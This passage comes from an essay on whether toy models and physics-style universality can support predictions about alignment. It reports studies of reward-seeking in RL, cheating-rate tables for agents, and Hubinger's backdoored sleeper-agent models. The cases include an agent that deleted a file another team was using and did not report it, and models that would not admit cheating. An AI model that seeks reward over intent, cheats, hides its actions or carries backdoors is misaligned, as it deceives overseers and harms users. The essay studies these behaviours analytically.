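where a is the speed of learning. While p is small, this means that 1/p falls at the rate a(x − y).

Meanwhile the model gets better at doing the tasks without thinking about reward, so the advantage x − y shrinks. If this advantage starts at g and decays exponentially at rate k, then 1/p falls by a total of ag/k. Reward-seeking therefore takes over only if ag/k is larger than about 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting share.

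Now suppose the model trains in N environments at once, and reward-seeking learned in one carries over fully to the others while ordinary skills do not carry over. This multiplies a by N, so reward-seeking takes over when N exceeds about k/(a g p₀).

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed if ag/k = 10 | Environments needed if ag/k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 |
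| 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 |

On a log-log plot, each column is a straight line with a slope of −1. The essay's fuller model also gives a nearly straight boundary and leads to the same hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. But the exact condition for this differs even between these two versions of the toy model. In the simplified version, reward-seeking must carry over better than ordinary skills. If both carry over equally well, k grows by the same factor as a, and diversity has no effect. In the essay's simulations, where the environments differ from one another, reward-seeking only had to carry over at least as well as ordinary skills.

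### The four requirements applied

No one seems to have published such an assessment, so the verdicts here rest on analogy with the physics.

The slope of the boundary is a good candidate for the named large-scale quantity. *Physics of RL* simulated environments arranged in three different geometries and found similar slopes, a result that it says "connects to renormalization and universality in physics". But the essay's formulas contain nothing specific to misbehaviour, so the slope would describe how a widely useful habit spreads, whether or not the habit is dangerous. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments, and the essay's author told another that a reward-seeker might behave perfectly well.

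The toy model also does a kind of coarse-graining, because it sorts every attempt into one of two types and discards all other details. Nobody has shown that this preserves the slope. Real reasoning can be partly about the grader, and a model that gets better at one type of attempt probably gets better at the other too. The essay excludes both possibilities and calls its assumptions "possibly unrealistic".

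There is no fixed point in the sense renormalization requires. Training settles into states with p near 0 or near 1, but these are end states of one model over time, like the equal sex ratio in Ronald Fisher's argument. Merging similar environments in pairs and recalculating the learning speeds might be a renormalization step, but the essay does not attempt it. Without such a step, there is no way to sort the details of training into relevant and irrelevant.

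Some details seem to grow in importance during training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which what a model brings into RL from earlier training strongly influences the result. The simplified formula has this property. If two runs begin with reward-seeking in 2 per cent and 1 per cent of attempts, then by the time 1/p has fallen by 40 in both, the shares are 10 per cent and 1.7 per cent, so a twofold difference has become sixfold. If many features of the starting model behave this way, a toy model would have to match all of them.

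Evidence that the toy and real models belong together is scarce and mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of an RL run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. The replication was a project for a training course, and the two models differ in much besides their RL, so it hardly refutes the original result. But it does mean we can't yet assume that language models respond to RL in the same way.

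*Physics of RL* argues that alignment can become an exact science only if "most microscopic details of training wash out", and presents its own quantities as candidates for what remains. Physicists have shown that microscopic details wash out in the Ising model, but for RL this is still a hope.

### Thresholds and rare events

Even if the slope turned out to be universal, a developer would still want to know whether a planned training run lies above or below the line, because that determines whether the run is safe. The answer depends on a, g, k and p₀. In the table, doubling ag/k halves the number of environments needed without changing the slope. The slope resembles a critical exponent and the position of the line resembles a critical temperature, so universality would give only the slope.

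A toy model can still help predict a non-universal quantity if someone measures the model's parameters in the target system. Ziming Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026) credits the Ising model with predicting the critical temperatures of some materials. The model gives the critical temperature as a multiple of the coupling J, so it can do this only for a material whose J is known. Likewise, to predict whether reward-seeking will take over in a real training run, a developer would have to measure the starting share and the learning speeds in that run.

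Rare behaviours are harder still, because models with nearly the same common behaviour can differ many times over in how often they produce rare behaviour. A language model produces each token with a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. Raising the score of an unlikely token by 2 makes it about seven times as likely but hardly changes the probability of a token that was already almost certain. Testing does not easily make up for this, because it takes about three million runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure happens in fewer than one run in a million.

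One promising exception is 2025 work by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, who estimated the probability that each of many prompts would make a model do something harmful. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, and forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which has its own small set of universal laws for the largest of many random numbers, so rare events can be regular too. But the forecast extends measurements of a model to more prompts for the same model, so it doesn't justify extending a result from a small model to a large one.

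The doubt is weaker for questions about trends. A toy model could correctly predict whether more diverse training favours reward-seeking, even if every number it produced were wrong.

### Targets that do not exist yet

Physicists could check whether xenon belonged to the Ising model's universality class by measuring xenon's critical exponents. Much of alignment research is about systems more capable than any that exist, so no one can measure their exponents or their rates of misbehaviour. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research gives this as a reason for changing its priorities. It writes that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", so it now mainly studies how trends such as longer RL tasks shape behaviour.

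People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built a stand-in for this situation by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. On many language tasks, GPT-4 did far better than its supervisor and came close to GPT-3.5. The improvement was much smaller when the task was to predict which chat responses people would prefer. The group also listed ways the real situation could differ. For example, human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than the weak model's errors were for GPT-4, and no experiment on GPT-4 can rule that out.

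Theorists conjectured the directed-percolation class and calculated its exponents decades before anyone measured them convincingly in a liquid crystal. Alignment researchers could also publish a number now and check it against each new generation of models. However, the theorists also specified features that put a system in the class, such as an inactive state that it cannot leave by itself. The search for such features in trained models is at an early stage. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one task or several in succession, using more than 100 different training sequences, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the environments strongly influenced which goals the agents pursued. A class could be built from this kind of regularity, but Brown and Young start from the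 observation that nobody has a principled account of how such agents generalize.

### Cheating in 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs

The best recent comparison suggests that misbehaviour differs between large models, so a toy model that matched one of them might not be informative about the rest. The comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The highest rates in the table come from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic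 AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

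The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. A toy model that cheated in 10 per cent of runs would overestimate the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra by a factor of twelve and underestimate the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash by a factor of six. Even the rates for two Gemini 4 models whose reports are dated six days apart differ by more than a factor of two.

This spread shows that the cheating rate is a non-universal quantity, so a developer has to measure it for each model. The models could still share a law, just as some magnets share exponents even though magnets' critical temperatures range from about one kelvin to more than a thousand. The rates of many models might fall on one curve if someone plotted them against the right property of their training, but developers seldom publish enough about their training to try.

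Models differ much less in whether they cheat than in how often. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

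Discussions of these results often extrapolate further, from minor tasks to serious ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that cheating on minor tasks is a sign of worse trouble where more is at stake. This treats the minor task as a toy model of the serious one. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That gives some support for a link between the two, but no way to convert a cheating rate of 4 per cent into a rate of serious misbehaviour. A model might be more careful when the stakes are high, or it might have more to gain by cheating.

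### Scale-aware interpretability

Lauren Greenspan and colleagues want to develop the missing theory. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, they propose using renormalization to guide tools that analyse the inside of a network. They argue that it forces a researcher to specify which scale a description applies to, which features matter at that scale, and how to discard the others safely. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the physicist's strict sense.

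Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of coarse-graining. The implicit kind happens within the network as it learns. A diffusion model, for example, has to recover the overall composition of a picture from heavy noise and fine textures from light noise, so the noise level acts as a scale. The explicit kind happens afterwards, when researchers apply an interpretability tool. If they enlarge a sparse autoencoder, a feature for "scientist" may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the tool's resolution should match the finest structure the network has learned. A coarser tool merges things that the network treats differently, and a finer one can produce unstable, meaningless features.

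Their main goal is separation of scales, a guarantee that whatever the tool discards has little influence on what remains. This would meet the requirement for a coarse-graining that preserves the quantity of interest, and it would address rare behaviour directly if the guarantee covered the worst case. Much depends on how the tool measures relevance. Suppose that typical directions in a network's activations have a variance of 1, while one direction is zero on almost every input and takes the value 10 on one input in a million, giving it a variance of about 0.0001. A tool that kept the highest-variance directions would discard this one, even if it triggered the network's only dangerous behaviour. The guarantee therefore has to concern the effect on behaviour, which is much harder to bound.

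The programme is also mostly about describing one network well. To justify a toy model, researchers would need to coarse-grain a small network and a large one and get the same description. Greenspan and colleagues list as an open question how much universality classes constrain a model's behaviour. They expect different choices of scale to usually give different flows, though some may converge on similar descriptions.

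### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed a different route, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, most systems in the world have compact summaries of everything about them that matters far away, and many different minds and machines will learn these same summaries. For example, someone across the room from a kettle can perceive things like its temperature and shape, but not the position of each molecule. If the hypothesis is right, a concept found in a small network has a good chance of recurring in a large one.

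Wentworth and David Lorell turned part of this into a theorem about natural latents. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. It is natural for two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, if the sets are independent given its value and either set alone is enough to determine that value. For example, the bias of a coin is approximately natural for two batches of 1,000 flips each, because the batches are independent given the bias and either one determines it to within about three percentage points.

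Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but use different latents. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the first agent's latent, A, and either set alone determines the second agent's latent, B. The value of B computed from X₁ must then always equal the value computed from X₂, even though the two values are independent given A. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so B is fixed once A is known, which makes B a function of A. If both latents are natural, each agent can translate the other's latent into its own. Wentworth and Lorell also showed that the result degrades gradually when the conditions hold only approximately.

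This argument gives a direct sufficient condition for two systems to share a concept, as Franklin asks of an explanation of universality, and it does so without a renormalization flow. For toy models, the hardest condition to meet is that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. Two language models trained on similar text plausibly meet it, but a network trained only on clock arithmetic shares very few observations with a language model. The theorem also doesn't establish that the concepts alignment depends on, such as what a user intends, have natural latents, and two systems that share a concept can still use it for opposite ends.

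### Measuring the pressures of training

The most recent attempt stays closer to experiment. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which pressures during RL make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several RL pipelines and models, and they argue that measurements would give researchers common ground in a debate that has so far relied on qualitative arguments. Like the earlier toy model, the framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

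The expression p(1 − p)(x − y) in the simplified formula above is an example of such a pressure. It is the covariance between the trait and the score. If a model reasons about its reward in 20 per cent of attempts and scores 0.7 on average in those and 0.6 in the others, the covariance is 0.016. Anyone with a record of the attempts can calculate this without assuming that a large model resembles a small one.

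Measuring the pressures in a training run is a real advance on a toy model whose parameters nobody has measured. It makes the named quantities concrete and shows where to look for exceptions. But the measurements describe only that run. To predict the next one, van der Weij and colleagues or others would still have to show that the pressures change predictably as models and training runs get larger.

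### One change at a time

Researchers can test toy models without waiting for a theory. Ziming Liu addresses the common complaint that a toy model's result may fail in a real model, or may hold there for entirely different reasons. Liu proposes interpolation, which means building a series of intermediate systems between the toy and the real model, changing one feature at each step. If the behaviour changes at some step, the feature changed at that step was responsible.

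Liu points out that AI researchers, unlike physicists, can simplify the network and the data separately. In a project Liu supervised, a diffusion model showed an intriguing effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A student reproduced the effect with a tiny network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the mechanism was the same, and the quantity measured in the toy model did not transfer. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and reducing the data to ten pictures, one per class. Any difference from the original would then be due to the data alone.

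The rice-pile experiments used the same reasoning, where changing only the shape of the grains revealed what the sandpile model had left out. *Physics of RL* recommends a similar approach. Researchers would build simple language models in which they can set the skill advantage and the starting share of reward-seeking, test the toy model's predictions on them, and only then attempt measurements on commercial training runs.

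Interpolation has a weakness that Liu does not discuss. If ten features separate the toy from the real system, a path between them has ten steps, but the features can be combined in 1,024 ways. Two features may matter only when both are present. The behaviour then changes when the second one is added, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the change to that feature alone. Repeating the path in a different order can catch this with few extra experiments. A more basic limit is that the path has to end at a system that exists.

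### Methods that researchers can test at full size

A method developed on a small model does not need a universality argument if someone then tests it on the large one. For example, engineers who choose a learning rate on a narrow network under μP find out whether it works when they train the wide network. They only need the toy model to find something worth trying, and if it doesn't work, the result is one failed experiment.

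This is also the best defence of the 2022 toy model of superposition. Greenspan and colleagues describe the path from that model to sparse autoencoders as an attractive pattern for the field, in which a hypothesis leads to a toy demonstration and then to a practical tool. Some critics of deep learning theory go further, arguing that simple toy models of superposition have produced more practical value than far more sophisticated mathematics, since at least one leading company uses tools derived from them. They add that even μP's scaling rules follow from a toy model, a stack of linear layers.

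The defence is fair, but it credits the toy model with inspiring a useful tool, and a tool can be useful even if the picture that inspired it is wrong. The evidence on neurons in large models suggests that this happened here to some extent. So the success of sparse autoencoders is a reason to keep building toy models, but only a weak reason to believe what a particular one implies about large networks.

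Safety tools are also harder to test at full size than a learning rate, which researchers can check by measuring the loss. Testing a method for detecting hidden aims requires a model whose aim is already known, so researchers usually have to train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether the method finds it. If the method finds 95 out of 100 planted aims, that is good evidence that it can detect planted aims, but aims that arise by themselves may look different inside a network. The models with planted aims are therefore toy models too, and it is again uncertain how well they represent their target.

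### Existence proofs

Some claims are so general that one counterexample refutes them. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This is enough to refute the claim that such training always removes hidden behaviour, whether or not these models resemble any others.

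Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive, but not whether it would arise without being planted. The August study of models that learned to cheat supports a stronger conclusion, because the serious misbehaviour developed from the cheating.

Existence proofs are more useful as warnings than as reassurance. A safety method that fails on a small model does not work in general, but one that succeeds may still fail on a larger model. Hubinger and colleagues found that the behaviour they planted survived best in their largest models. Size was therefore one of the details that mattered, and a study of only the small models would have overstated how well the safety methods worked.

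### Trust before explanation

The best reply to all these doubts is that physicists began to rely on the Ising model because of measurements, when none of them could have met the four requirements. It seems unfair to ask more of alignment researchers, and Batterman and Rice's stricter standard applies to explaining with a model, not to using one.

Measurement can come first, as the reply says, but the comparison with xenon had three features that most alignment toy models lack. The model gave a number without using any data from fluids, the main rival theory gave a clearly different value, and researchers could measure the fluid itself.

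A similar test could work for the reward-seeking toy. In the simplified version, lowering the starting share p₀ from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent means reward-seeking needs ten times as many environments to take over. Biologists use a slightly different rule for competing types, replicator dynamics, in which the log-odds rise at the rate a(x − y) regardless of p. Under that rule, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of 1/p₀, so the same change requires 1.5 times as many. Ten and 1.5 are much easier to tell apart than the exponents 1/3 and 1/2 that physicists had to distinguish in the 1960s.

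A team could set the starting share by fine-tuning, as *Physics of RL* suggests, and count the environments. If several families of language models gave a factor near ten, researchers would have good reason to use the toy model for this one ratio in similar training runs, much as physicists used the Ising model for β in similar fluids. They would still have to measure the threshold in each run. Since the two rules differ only in how training updates the odds, a new training algorithm could change the ratio.
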